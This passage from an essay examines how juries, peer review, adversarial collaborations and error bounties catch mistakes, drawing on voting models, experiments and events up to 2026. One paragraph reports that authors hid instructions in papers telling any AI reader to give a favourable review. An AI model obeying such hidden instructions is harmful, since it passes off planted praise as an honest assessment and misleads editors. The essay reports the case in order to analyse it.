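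Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Deliberative Voting*, go further and prove that once jurors can talk, every voting rule short of unanimity allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. If the jurors settle on a verdict and all vote for it, no single juror can change the result by voting differently, whether the rule requires seven votes or eleven. Under unanimity, a single juror can block a conviction, which rules out some of these outcomes. The theorem does not determine which outcome a particular jury will reach, and some are bad, since agreeing to ignore the evidence and always convict is an equilibrium under the non-unanimous rules.

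Feddersen told Chen, in *Judging the jury vote* (2002), that requiring a unanimous verdict did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested these ideas in a laboratory. Participants in groups of three or six each received a private clue about which of two states, representing guilt and innocence, was true. Some groups decided by majority and others needed unanimity to convict, and some could deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for guilt even when their own clue pointed to innocence, much as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted.

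Contrary to the prediction, the groups as a whole wrongly convicted less often under unanimity than under majority rule. One possible reason is that, under unanimity, a single juror who sincerely votes to acquit can block a conviction. If three of the twelve jurors in the earlier example always followed their own impressions and the other nine kept to their strategy, the share of innocent defendants convicted would fall from 0.69 per cent to about 0.02 per cent.

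The experiment is good evidence that some people vote strategically, but it gives a designer little reason to abandon unanimity for fear of convicting the innocent. The risk of acquitting the guilty is harder to dismiss, unless the jurors talk honestly or the prosecution can try again.

### Jurors who lean too early

All these models assume that jurors interpret each piece of evidence correctly before combining it with the rest. The psychologists Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo found that people often distort new evidence to fit the verdict they already favour. The American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) describes their two experiments, one with 248 students and one with 148 prospective jurors at a Wisconsin courthouse.

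Participants first watched an official video that told them not to reach hasty conclusions. They then read the background to a case, the opening arguments and the witnesses' statements. As they went along, they recorded which side each piece of evidence favoured, which verdict they leaned towards and how confident they were that this verdict would win.

Among the students, 75 per cent distorted the evidence at least somewhat in favour of the verdict they were leaning towards, as did 85 per cent of the prospective jurors. The distortion was about twice as large among the prospective jurors, and it grew with confidence. Asking people to record a leaning after each piece of evidence may have encouraged them to defend it, and the participants did not deliberate. Even so, the official warning clearly did not prevent the distortion.

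A small bias in how a juror weighs evidence can have a large effect on her conclusion. Suppose a court hears ten equally strong pieces of evidence, five for each side, alternating and starting with the prosecution. Each piece should double the odds in favour of the side it supports, so a fair juror who starts at even odds also finishes there. Another juror also starts at even odds but leans towards guilt after the first piece, and from then on lets each defence item reduce the odds of guilt by a factor of only 1.5. She finishes at odds of about 4.2 to 1, or an 81 per cent probability of guilt. If the defence had gone first, the same bias towards the first side heard would have left her at 19 per cent.

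A probability of 81 per cent is too low to convict under Blackstone's ratio, but it would easily win a civil case. Jurors are also likely to share the error, because they all hear the evidence in the same order. A designer can check for it by giving different panels the same test case with the evidence in different orders. If the verdicts change, the order is influencing decisions that should depend on the evidence.

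Opposing presenters may weaken an expectation that the judge brings into court, as they did in the 1972 experiment by Thibaut, Walker and Lind that Damaška criticised. But most of Carlson and Russo's participants distorted the evidence even though they read both sides' arguments. An opponent may therefore do more to reduce a prejudice that exists before the trial than a preference that forms during it.

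### England's argument about juries

The Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales, had 80,829 cases waiting at the end of June 2026, according to Lithgow's *Controversial plan to curb jury trials scrapped*. The number had almost doubled since 2020. Sir Brian Leveson, a former senior judge who reviewed the courts for the government, had proposed replacing the jury with a professional judge and two magistrates in cases with a likely sentence of three years or less. Magistrates, who are mostly trained volunteers, usually try minor offences in panels of three.

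The government preferred a professional judge sitting alone. The Ministry of Justice's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) sets out the plan ministers put to Parliament that February. The plan covered "either-way" offences, which either a magistrates' court or the Crown Court can try, when the likely sentence was three years or less. Defendants would lose the right to insist on a Crown Court trial for these offences, and a judge alone would also hear some long and technical fraud cases. David Lammy, then justice secretary, had told MPs that almost three quarters of Crown Court trials would keep their juries (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

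Ministers defended the change mainly as a way to reduce delay. One told Parliament that Lord Burnett, a former head of the judiciary, expected an "enormous" saving of time, and that the attorney general of Ontario had said trials without juries were faster there (Hansard, 2026). The Institute for Government, a research organisation, estimated that the plan would save less than 10 per cent of Crown Court time. It thought the government's modelling was sound but some of its assumptions were highly uncertain. Opponents such as JUSTICE, a legal charity, argued that investment and better case management would reduce the backlog without removing juries.

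Other arguments concerned legitimacy, meaning whether the public has reason to accept a court's authority. More than 3,200 people, including 22 retired judges, signed a letter against the plan before MPs first voted on it in March (New Law Journal, *MPs dissent but deliver on jury trials*, 2026). MPs still backed the bill by 304 votes to 203. Leveson had found no constitutional right to a jury. The courts minister, Sarah Sackman, argued that fair process and freedom from bias can exist without a jury (Parallel Parliament, *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate*, 2026).

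In the same debate, the Green MP Siân Berry objected that the bill would in effect abolish "jury equity", the power of jurors to acquit someone they think the law should not punish. This is an argument against judging juries by accuracy alone. Defenders of jury equity want jurors to be free to acquit even a defendant who did what the prosecution alleges, although that verdict would be factually wrong.

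Accuracy received less attention, though the Criminal Bar Association, which represents criminal barristers, raised it as an objection to the part of the plan that survives. According to Nation.Cymru's *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says*, the association said the changes would send magistrates 25,000 more cases a year, including 5,500 that juries now try, and that these volunteers were "completely unequipped" for the complex assaults and sexual offences among those cases.

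Condorcet's arithmetic shows how accurate a professional judge must be to outperform a jury. If eleven jurors are each right 60 per cent of the time and err independently, the judge must be right more than 75 per cent of the time. If the jurors share errors as in the earlier example, 68 per cent is enough.

Leveson's mixed panel could be less accurate than a professional judge alone. Suppose the judge is right 75 per cent of the time, each of the two magistrates is right 60 per cent of the time, and all three err independently. If they decide by majority, the panel is right only 72 per cent of the time, because the magistrates sometimes outvote the better judge. Adding the magistrates improves accuracy only if each is right more than about 63 per cent of the time. Nobody can work out these percentages from real verdicts, and even frequent agreement between judges and juries would not show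 which of them was right when they differed.

On 4 October 2026 the government dropped the plan for either-way cases. In the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026), the new justice secretary, Alex Norris, said he had heard "the strength of feeling" about it and could now start the other reforms earlier. His reasons were about legitimacy and delay. Scottish Legal News reports in *Westminster's Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials* that the House of Commons Justice Committee had also criticised the government for not publishing firmer evidence that trials without juries save time.

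The retreat was partial. Professional judges would still hear some long fraud cases alone, which the ministry justifies by the burden that months of evidence place on jurors. Magistrates would be able to pass longer sentences, and the courts would decide where to send either-way cases, whatever the defendant wants. The amended bill, which is not yet law, passed the Commons on 13 October and reached its report stage in the House of Lords on 1 December, according to UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026).

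That day the government also promised a change that does concern accuracy. Professional judges would have to warn juries about common misconceptions in sexual offence cases, such as the idea that a genuine victim reports the crime immediately, unless they thought a warning unnecessary. IBTimes UK's *UK Government Moves to Stop Rape Victims Being Judged* notes that official guidance already recommends such warnings. These misconceptions are a good target because jurors who all share one cannot correct it by voting. But the jurors in Wisconsin had watched a warning too, and somebody should test the new warning on mock juries before relying on it.

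## Peer review: checking without an opponent

Peer review has no equivalent of the defence lawyer, whose job is to argue against the prosecution. The author, who wants the paper published, both gathers the evidence and argues from it, work that a criminal trial divides between the police and the prosecutor. The editor usually also hears from two or three reviewers, but they lose nothing if the paper turns out to be wrong.

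Reviewers do part of that job, with less reason to do it well. A defence lawyer can win by finding a hole in the prosecution's case, but a reviewer who finds one in a statistical analysis gets only thanks, and loses time for her own research. Heesen and Bright (2021), in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, point out that scientists review only because they want to or feel they ought to, and that editors keep asking until somebody agrees. The person who agrees may be the one who finds it hardest to refuse. In one trial at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, reviewers without special training spent about 108 minutes on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

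Reviewers also lack a defence lawyer's access to the evidence. They usually see the author's tables and graphs but rarely the raw data. If an author ran eight analyses and reported only the best one, the manuscript may contain no trace of the other seven. A suspicious reader could assume the worst about missing results, as the buyer does in Milgrom's model, but only if he knew they existed.

The exchange between the two sides is short as well. At the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, authors had one week to answer their reviews, with some further discussion possible. Journals often allow a round or two of revision, spread over months. Reviewers can't press an author on an evasive answer while she is giving it, and nobody goes looking for evidence against her claims. In the experiment with law students, pairing an advocate with a neutral party tilted the facts towards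 the advocate. An editor should expect a larger tilt, because reviewers bring few facts of their own.

### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers have measured how much reviewers miss by adding errors to manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers report. In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues sent a manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors to 262 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The reviewers missed two thirds of the major errors, and about 7 per cent of the reviewers recommended acceptance.

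The same year, Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses with the authors' permission and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Nobody found more than five, according to the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997). The researchers had also hidden the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. Neither change affected the number of weaknesses found.

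Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, gave 607 *BMJ* reviewers three test papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Some attended a training session after the first paper, some used a self-taught package, and the rest had no training.

| | Major errors or weaknesses planted | Found by the average reviewer |
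|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 | About a third |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.58 |
| Second paper | 9 | 2.71 |
| Third paper | 9 | 3.0 |

These counts may make reviewers look slightly worse than they are, since a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the others. But Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not reject the papers reported fewer errors than those who did. Over 60 per cent of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed that its method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the others.

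Editors normally ask more than one reviewer, which helps if the reviewers notice different errors. If each finds 29 per cent of the major errors, as on the first *BMJ* paper, and they err independently, two reviewers together find 49 per cent, three find 64 per cent, and it takes seven to find 90 per cent. In practice reviewers tend to notice the same conspicuous errors, so the real gain is smaller, just as extra jurors add little when they share their mistakes.

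Training had only a slight effect in the *BMJ* trial. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled that trial with three others, for a total of 616 reviewers, and found no effect of training on review quality. The results varied enough, however, that a modest benefit is still possible.

Giving reviewers a precise list of things to check looks more promising. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial each used an online tool to judge whether one manuscript had properly reported nine items. They judged an average of 6.39 items correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual reviewers. The task was narrow, however, because a checklist can show that a paper fails to explain how the patients were randomised, but not whether an explanation is true.

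### The same paper before two committees

Most editorial decisions, unlike planted errors, have no known right answer. NeurIPS has twice measured whether two groups of reviewers reach the same decision, which is easier than measuring whether the decision is right. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence, then the conference's chairs, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. They revisited the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021, in which the reviewers did not know that a second committee had the same paper.

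| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 15% |

The two committees agreed on more than three quarters of the papers in 2021, yet about half the conference programme would have changed with different reviewers. Both figures come from the same decisions. Overall agreement was high because most submissions are rejected and the committees agreed on most of the rejections, but this didn't make the choice of accepted papers more consistent.

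The two committees hardly agreed on which papers were best. In 2021, one chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other chose 25. Only three papers were on both lists, and chance alone would have produced about one.

If every paper had one right decision, one committee must have been wrong about each of the 203 papers on which they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 11.5 per cent. It could be far higher, because they may also have made the same wrong decision on papers where they agreed. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by counting the references, and so agree on every paper without learning anything about its quality.

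In the 2014 data, after an adjustment for harsh and lenient markers, about half of the variation in reviewers' scores came from subjective opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. Accepted papers' scores had no significant relation to their citation counts seven years later, though higher scores did go with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but Cortes and Lawrence reasonably conclude that the reviewers were better at spotting poor papers than good ones.

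In 2021, when two committees disagreed about a paper, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers who had handled it the other committee's reviews. Of those who answered, 48 per cent said the paper could reasonably have been accepted or rejected, 45 per cent thought their own committee had been right and 7 per cent thought the other had. In some cases, though, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a close earlier paper that the other had missed, and an opponent would have had a strong reason to point out the error in the proof to both.

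Some authors also wrote careful replies only to the committee that seemed more likely to accept them, which may have added to the disagreement.

### Invented data and rival reviewers

Every planted error was visible on the page, but someone who invents data can choose numbers that agree with each other and with the theory, so even a careful reader may find nothing wrong. Heesen and Bright quote a criminologist who concluded that reading a paper is "neither a replication nor a lie-detecting device". They also cite evidence that reviewers who suspect fraud are reluctant to say so. An accusation could start a long quarrel, and a reviewer can reject the paper on other grounds instead.

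A scandal at Yale, which William Broad reported in *Science* in 1980, shows how hard it can be to expose invented data. In 1978 Helena Wachslicht-Rodbard, a young researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, sent the *New England Journal of Medicine* a paper on insulin and anorexia. The journal asked Philip Felig of Yale to review it. Felig passed it to a junior colleague, Vijay Soman, who was working on the same problem, and the two recommended rejecting it.

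Soman and Felig then sent a paper of their own to the *American Journal of Medicine*. The journal happened to ask Wachslicht-Rodbard's supervisor to review it. He passed the manuscript to her, and she recognised passages from her own. She pressed for an investigation for about a year, and during that time the journal published their paper. In February 1980 an outside auditor examined Soman's records, and Soman admitted falsifying data.

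Unlike most reviewers, Wachslicht-Rodbard had a motive to persist, because she had been wronged. The copied passages also gave her a clue that no other reader would have noticed. Even so, the false data came to light only when somebody examined the records.

Peer review can also fail because a reviewer has too strong a motive to obstruct a paper. The best-qualified reviewers often work on the same question as the author, and delaying the paper by a few months may let them publish first. A rival could be a useful opponent if everyone knew he was one. In court, the judge takes into account that a lawyer is paid to attack, and the other side can answer him. But an anonymous rival has the authority of a neutral expert, and the author cannot point out what he stands to gain.

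Computer simulations of refereeing suggest that indifferent reviewers who accept weak papers harm the literature more than selfish ones who block good papers. In these simulations, editors could reduce but not eliminate the harm by dropping bad reviewers and asking an extra reviewer to settle disagreements.

Editors can be so used to undemanding reviews that they fail to recognise a fake one. Retraction Watch (2016) reported that an impostor had written the reviews of a paper on heart failure drugs. One review praised the "wonderful major text", added "Good job!" and asked only for a correction to a statistic printed as 0.000. The editors later published the reviews and admitted that they had missed fairly obvious clues.

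### Publishing first and reviewing later

Heesen and Bright conclude from such evidence that journals should stop reviewing papers before publication. Authors would post their work online when they thought it ready, and journals would then review it and select the papers they considered best. Other scientists could use new results months earlier, and nobody would have to review a paper that did not interest them. Careers would depend less on the opinion of three early readers and more on the whole field's later judgment of the work. Much of mathematics and physics already works roughly this way.

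Their argument depends on placing the burden of proof on defenders of peer review. Where there is no empirical evidence that peer review improves science, they count the point as neutral, and on that basis they find every consideration either neutral or in favour of abolition. But they acknowledge two serious unknowns. Without peer review, journalists and policymakers would lose a rough guarantee that at least one disinterested expert had found a paper worth publishing. Famous scientists might also get even more of the attention, since unknown authors could no longer win readers by getting into a leading journal. A harm that nobody has measured may still be large, so a cautious reformer could accept all their evidence and try the change in one field first.

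*Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022) also objects that Heesen and Bright leave out the cost of changing over, some ways review before publication may prevent bias, and the burden of the many extra papers that would appear.

Supporters of abolition tend to think that last burden is light. Experimental History's *The dance of the naked emperors* argues that readers quickly learn to ignore bad papers, as they do junk mail, and that science depends on how many good ones there are. An essay in Times Higher Education replies that without journals, finding those good papers would be a nightmare. The two sides disagree partly about who should separate the good papers from the bad. If three reviewers do this reasonably well, a thousand readers don't have to, and the NeurIPS results suggest that reviewers can at least remove much of the weakest work.

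Peer review also changes the papers that are accepted. Gretchen Purcell and Frank Davidoff compared seven articles in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* with the manuscripts first submitted and counted 206 substantial changes, according to the Peer Review Congress abstracts. Nearly half supplied missing information, often about the study's limitations. Only about 7 per cent corrected something inaccurate. The sample is tiny, and the count does not separate the reviewers' work from the editors'. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of clinical trials.

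Heesen and Bright accept that feedback improves papers and expect colleagues to keep giving it, but authors would then be free to ignore it. An advocate would most like to leave out her paper's limitations, so the power to withhold publication until she mentions them is probably the part of peer review most worth keeping. A journal could keep that power and still let the author post the first version online.

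### When papers become cheap

Peer review has always depended on authors to do much of the sorting themselves. Writing a paper takes months, and submitting it to a leading journal that is sure to reject it wastes more time, so many authors don't submit such papers. Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Will anyone review this paper?*, model what happens when authors hold back less.

Suppose 1,000 authors each have one paper, and a leading journal has room for 200. Getting in is worth five times the burden of submitting, so an author submits if she thinks her chance is at least one in five. Authors and reviewers both judge quality with some error, and at first their errors are equally large. The table shows roughly how many authors submit according to the model's equations.

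| | Success worth 5 times the cost of submitting | Success worth 10 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers as accurate as authors | 550 | 740 |
| Reviewers' typical error twice as large | 660 | 900 |

Halving the cost of submitting raises the number of authors who submit from 550 to 740. The journal must then overwork its good reviewers or recruit worse ones. If the reviewers' typical error doubles as a result, weak papers have a better chance of acceptance, and 900 authors submit. The reviewers then have nearly two thirds more work than at the start, and the journal still publishes 200 papers. An industry short of workers could raise wages, but Bergstrom and Gross note that journals mostly pay their reviewers nothing.

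Some journals may not mind inaccurate reviews. In the model from *Academic Journals, Incentives, and the Quality of Peer Review*, a journal that wants a high rejection rate gains by making its reviews less accurate, because that attracts more mediocre papers to reject.

AI has made writing much faster, and the table understates the effect because it holds the number of papers fixed. An author with a language model can produce two or three papers in the time one used to take, while a careful reviewer still needs hours for each. Some of these papers contain material that nobody has read. According to ChatAI's summary, a study in *The Lancet* found invented references in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

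AI can also make checking less work. At the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Nitya Thakkar and colleagues had AI check more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and alert the reviewers to vague or mistaken comments. About 27 per cent of the reviewers who received this feedback revised their reviews. The experiment shows that some reviewers will accept such help, but it did not test whether they found more of the errors in the papers.

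Many reviewers have gone further and let a model write the review. ICLR's rules for 2026 required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for the result. Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that models had written 21 per cent of that year's reviews entirely. According to Bergstrom and Gross, some reviewers use models this way even at venues that forbid it. This is unsurprising, since a generated review saves the reviewer hours and an editor can rarely prove where it came from.

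In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found that authors had hidden instructions in 17 papers, in white or tiny type, telling any AI reading them to give a favourable review. A human reviewer would not see the instructions, but one who pasted the file into a chatbot might pass on its praise as their own opinion.

arXiv, the online archive where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before review, shows how a system with very light checking copes with the flood. Volunteers screen its submissions but do not review them in depth. In late 2025 its computer science section began to require outside peer review for survey articles and opinion papers, because arXiv lacked the means to check them itself, as The Decoder reported. The best-known example of publishing first had started to depend on the reviewers it was supposed to make unnecessary.

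404 Media reported in May 2026 that arXiv would ban authors for a year if they submitted obviously machine-made work. According to CERN Courier (2026), the evidence must be beyond dispute, such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover note from the model asking the author to fill in the real numbers. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes doubts that arXiv can enforce the rule at the scale required. The rule also catches only careless authors, since someone who deletes the note and checks the references can still submit a worthless paper.

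On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. The limit gives researchers a reason to be selective without charging them a fee. A researcher with four drafts must now decide which two are best, and she can judge that better than an overworked volunteer can. But the limit doesn't stop more people from submitting one or two papers each.

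## Giving scientific claims a real opponent

Helena Wachslicht-Rodbard pursued the false data at Yale because somebody had copied her work. Most frauds don't give anyone such a personal reason to pursue them, but scientists compete for credit, so some of them have a reason to doubt what others publish. Several reformers have tried to organise this rivalry. Their designs differ mainly in who the opponent is and what the opponent gains by being right.

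### What competition for credit does well

Science mostly follows the priority rule, under which the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. Some philosophers think this helps science by spreading researchers across rival approaches. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists trying to find a molecule's structure. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more promising, so every sensible chemist chooses it. The community then never finds the structure if model building was the only method that would have worked.

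Suppose 80 chemists can work on a problem by crystallography or model-building. With enough people, crystallography has a 50 per cent chance of success and model-building 30 per cent, and the two never both succeed. In one of Kitcher's formulas, *n* people give a method a share 1 − e^(−*kn*) of its full chance of success. If *k* is 0.1, ten people give it 63 per cent of that chance and thirty give it 95 per cent, so the first few people add the most.

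If all 80 chemists use crystallography, the community has a 50 per cent chance of success. Suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. A chemist who uses crystallography like everyone else has a 0.6 per cent chance of winning. If he alone builds models, his chance is 2.9 per cent, so he switches. Others follow until 51 are using crystallography and 29 are building models, when nobody gains by switching. The community's chance of success is now 78 per cent. A ruler who cared only about the truth and could tell each chemist what to do would raise that by less than one percentage point.

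Greed works less well when a method achieves little until many people work on it, a case Kitcher also considers. If model-building needs 20 people to reach its full potential, his formula for this case gives a lone model-builder only a 0.2 per cent chance of the prize, so everyone stays with the method the others are using. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director whose students follow when the director changes method. If ten people switch together, each has a 1.5 per cent chance.

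In 2003, Michael Strevens defended the priority rule by arguing that society gains little when someone makes the same discovery a second time, so it has little reason to reward the repeat. But his model and Kitcher's assume that scientists know how many others are using each method and how likely each method is to succeed, and real scientists often know neither. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon showed that slightly weakening these two assumptions makes the models behave quite differently, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*.

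### Why the same reward encourages haste

Kitcher also assumed that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct, so a chemist who announces the wrong structure wins nothing. In most fields, scientists get credit for a result long before anyone knows whether it is right. Remco Heesen argued in 2018 that this makes some unreliable research inevitable, because a scientist gains by publishing sooner and suffers only part of the harm if hurried work turns out to be wrong.

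Suppose a biologist can publish six careful papers a year, each 90 per cent likely to be right, or twelve hurried ones, each 60 per cent likely. Each paper earns her one unit of credit, and she loses five if someone exposes it as wrong. If other scientists check a fraction *c* of all papers and catch every error in them, careful work earns her 6 − 3*c* on average and hurried work 12 − 24*c*. Careful work therefore earns her more credit only if they check more than about 29 per cent of papers.

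But the priority rule gives scientists little reason to check each other's findings, since someone who repeats an experiment and gets the same result has discovered nothing new. *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero 2017) argues that the rule systematically discourages replication, and that Kitcher and Strevens could praise it only by assuming that published findings would replicate.

People who want glory may also invent results. *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Kitcher would answer that exposure can ruin a career. That threat deters fraud only if someone is likely to check the results.

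Choosing scientists who love the truth may not solve the problem either. Liam Kofi Bright argued in 2017 that a sincere wish to spread the truth could produce more fraud than a wish for credit. A scientist who is certain of her theory may falsify a disappointing result to persuade her colleagues. She also expects later experiments to prove her right, so she may not fear being checked.

### Rivals who design one experiment

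In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design a study together and fix their predictions in advance. An early example, published in 1988, examined whether people perform better when they help to set their own goals at work. Miriam Erez had found that they did, while Gary Latham had found that assigned goals worked just as well. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they compared their methods, listed the differences and tested them in joint experiments.

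Much of the disagreement came from how the experimenters had assigned the goals. Erez told participants only what they had to achieve, while Latham also told them why. Assigned goals that came with an explanation worked about as well as goals that people had helped to set. The dispute suited this design because both sides already agreed on how to measure performance and could easily repeat each other's procedures.

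Theories of consciousness are much harder to compare. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested two of the best known. Integrated information theory (IIT) equates consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters think the relevant network lies mainly at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central part.

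Leading supporters of both theories joined neutral researchers in the Cogitate Consortium. They agreed on the experiment, the predictions and what would count as failure. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data without the theories' supporters.

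The study recruited 256 people. They watched faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The teams scanned 120 participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow, and measured the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. At least two laboratories used each technique. For the two scanning techniques, the researchers refined their analysis on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest.

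| | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about a picture | Mainly at the back; the prefrontal cortex adds nothing | The prefrontal cortex holds it too | Both areas held the picture's category. The back also held its orientation, but the prefrontal cortex mostly did not |
| What happens while the picture stays visible | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it vanishes | Some activity at the back lasted. The prefrontal cortex responded when the picture appeared but not when it vanished |
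| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back, throughout the experience | Specialised visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither. A second measure found brief links to the prefrontal cortex |

GNWT's clearest failure was its prediction that the prefrontal cortex would respond when a picture vanished. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, though a wider search found one that responded earlier than predicted. Other parts of the brain did respond when the picture vanished, so weak instruments probably don't explain the missing prefrontal response.

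IIT's clearest failure was the missing synchrony. Its supporters have a better excuse, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for this test, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. But the theory also did not easily explain why information about a face's orientation faded after half a second while the face stayed on the screen.

Neither camp gave up its theory. Commenting on a 2023 draft, IIT's supporters took the results as evidence that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. GNWT's supporters emphasised the brief burst of information in the prefrontal cortex, and have since published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. The study gave the opposing sides shared evidence but no judge, since the consortium declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

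The early results also attracted publicity. In 2023 the neuroscientist Christof Koch conceded his bet with the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find the signature of consciousness in the brain by then. Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* describes the Cogitate results as support for that concession. The joint experiment did not make the wider dispute friendlier. Later that year more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling IIT pseudoscience, partly to protest how the press had presented the theory.

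The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who was not part of the consortium, thought no single experiment could have refuted either theory, because the two differ too much in their assumptions and aims. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson concerns the measurements, since other theories share some of the predictions. Ferrante and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment tested where in the brain each theory places consciousness, so supporters can revise that claim and keep the theory's mathematical or computational core.

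The study still produced failed predictions that the losing side could not easily blame on a hostile experimenter, because that side had approved the methods. Neither camp could have achieved this alone, though it may matter more to undecided scientists than to the rivals. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who did most to promote adversarial collaboration, found that his own opponents rarely changed their minds.

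Time and money limit how often anyone can do this. The study took about seven years and a grant of roughly $5 million. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 biological theories of consciousness, which would make 231 possible pairs to test. Work on these two theories continues in monkeys and mice, under a plan that Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

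Ferrante and colleagues want a formal way to combine results that differ in importance. A simple start would be to ask each camp, before the experiment, how likely each result is if its theory is true and if it is false. Suppose GNWT's supporters had said that a prefrontal response to a picture vanishing was 90 per cent likely if their theory is true and 30 per cent likely if it is false. Finding no response would then divide the odds that the theory is true by seven (0.7/0.1). Any supporter who thought this too harsh would have to object before seeing the data.

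### Paying people to find errors

Many influential papers have no rival researchers trying to refute them. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that helped promote austerity in Europe. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, tried to reproduce its results for a class and found that a key calculation left out five of the 20 countries it should have included. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted this and other errors but stood by their overall conclusion.

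Nature Careers' *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that the psychologist Malte Elson uses this case to argue that science relies too much on luck to find mistakes. In February 2024 he and his colleagues started ERROR, a programme modelled on the "bug bounties" that software companies pay hackers for reporting security flaws.

ERROR chooses highly cited papers, mostly in psychology, and asks the authors for permission to check their data and code. It pays a reviewer up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, with larger bonuses for more serious errors, up to 2,500 francs. Authors receive 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

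ERROR decides how serious each error is, because a reviewer might exaggerate one to earn a larger bonus. Unlike most peer reviewers, the programme's critics are rewarded for finding faults and have access to the data.

Getting authors' permission has been the hardest part. By August 2024, 134 papers had been selected, but only 17 authors had agreed. The University of Bern's *ERROR* says that both authors and reviewers have little to gain and much to lose. A few hundred extra francs will not persuade many authors to risk their reputations. Many of the best-qualified reviewers are doctoral students or junior researchers, who may later need jobs from the people they criticise.

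In the first review, Russ Poldrack checked a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel and found only minor errors. According to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, Poldrack examined a tenth of the studies that the paper drew on, and Wessel found more errors when he rechecked all of them. Wessel then used a simulation to estimate a 96 per cent chance that at least one error remained.

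By July 2025, ERROR had published four full reviews out of about 100 planned, Elson wrote in *The ERROR project*. One found a major error that affected a core conclusion of a 2018 paper linking police use of lethal force to racial bias in the surrounding region. ERROR recommended a correction and held up the lead author, Eric Hehman, as an example because he responded so openly.

Four papers are too few to estimate how common such errors are, and authors who agree to a check are probably more careful than those who refuse. ERROR has a budget of 250,000 francs for four years. If it completes 100 reviews, it will have 2,500 francs for each, which would not cover the maximum bonus and the author's fee every time.

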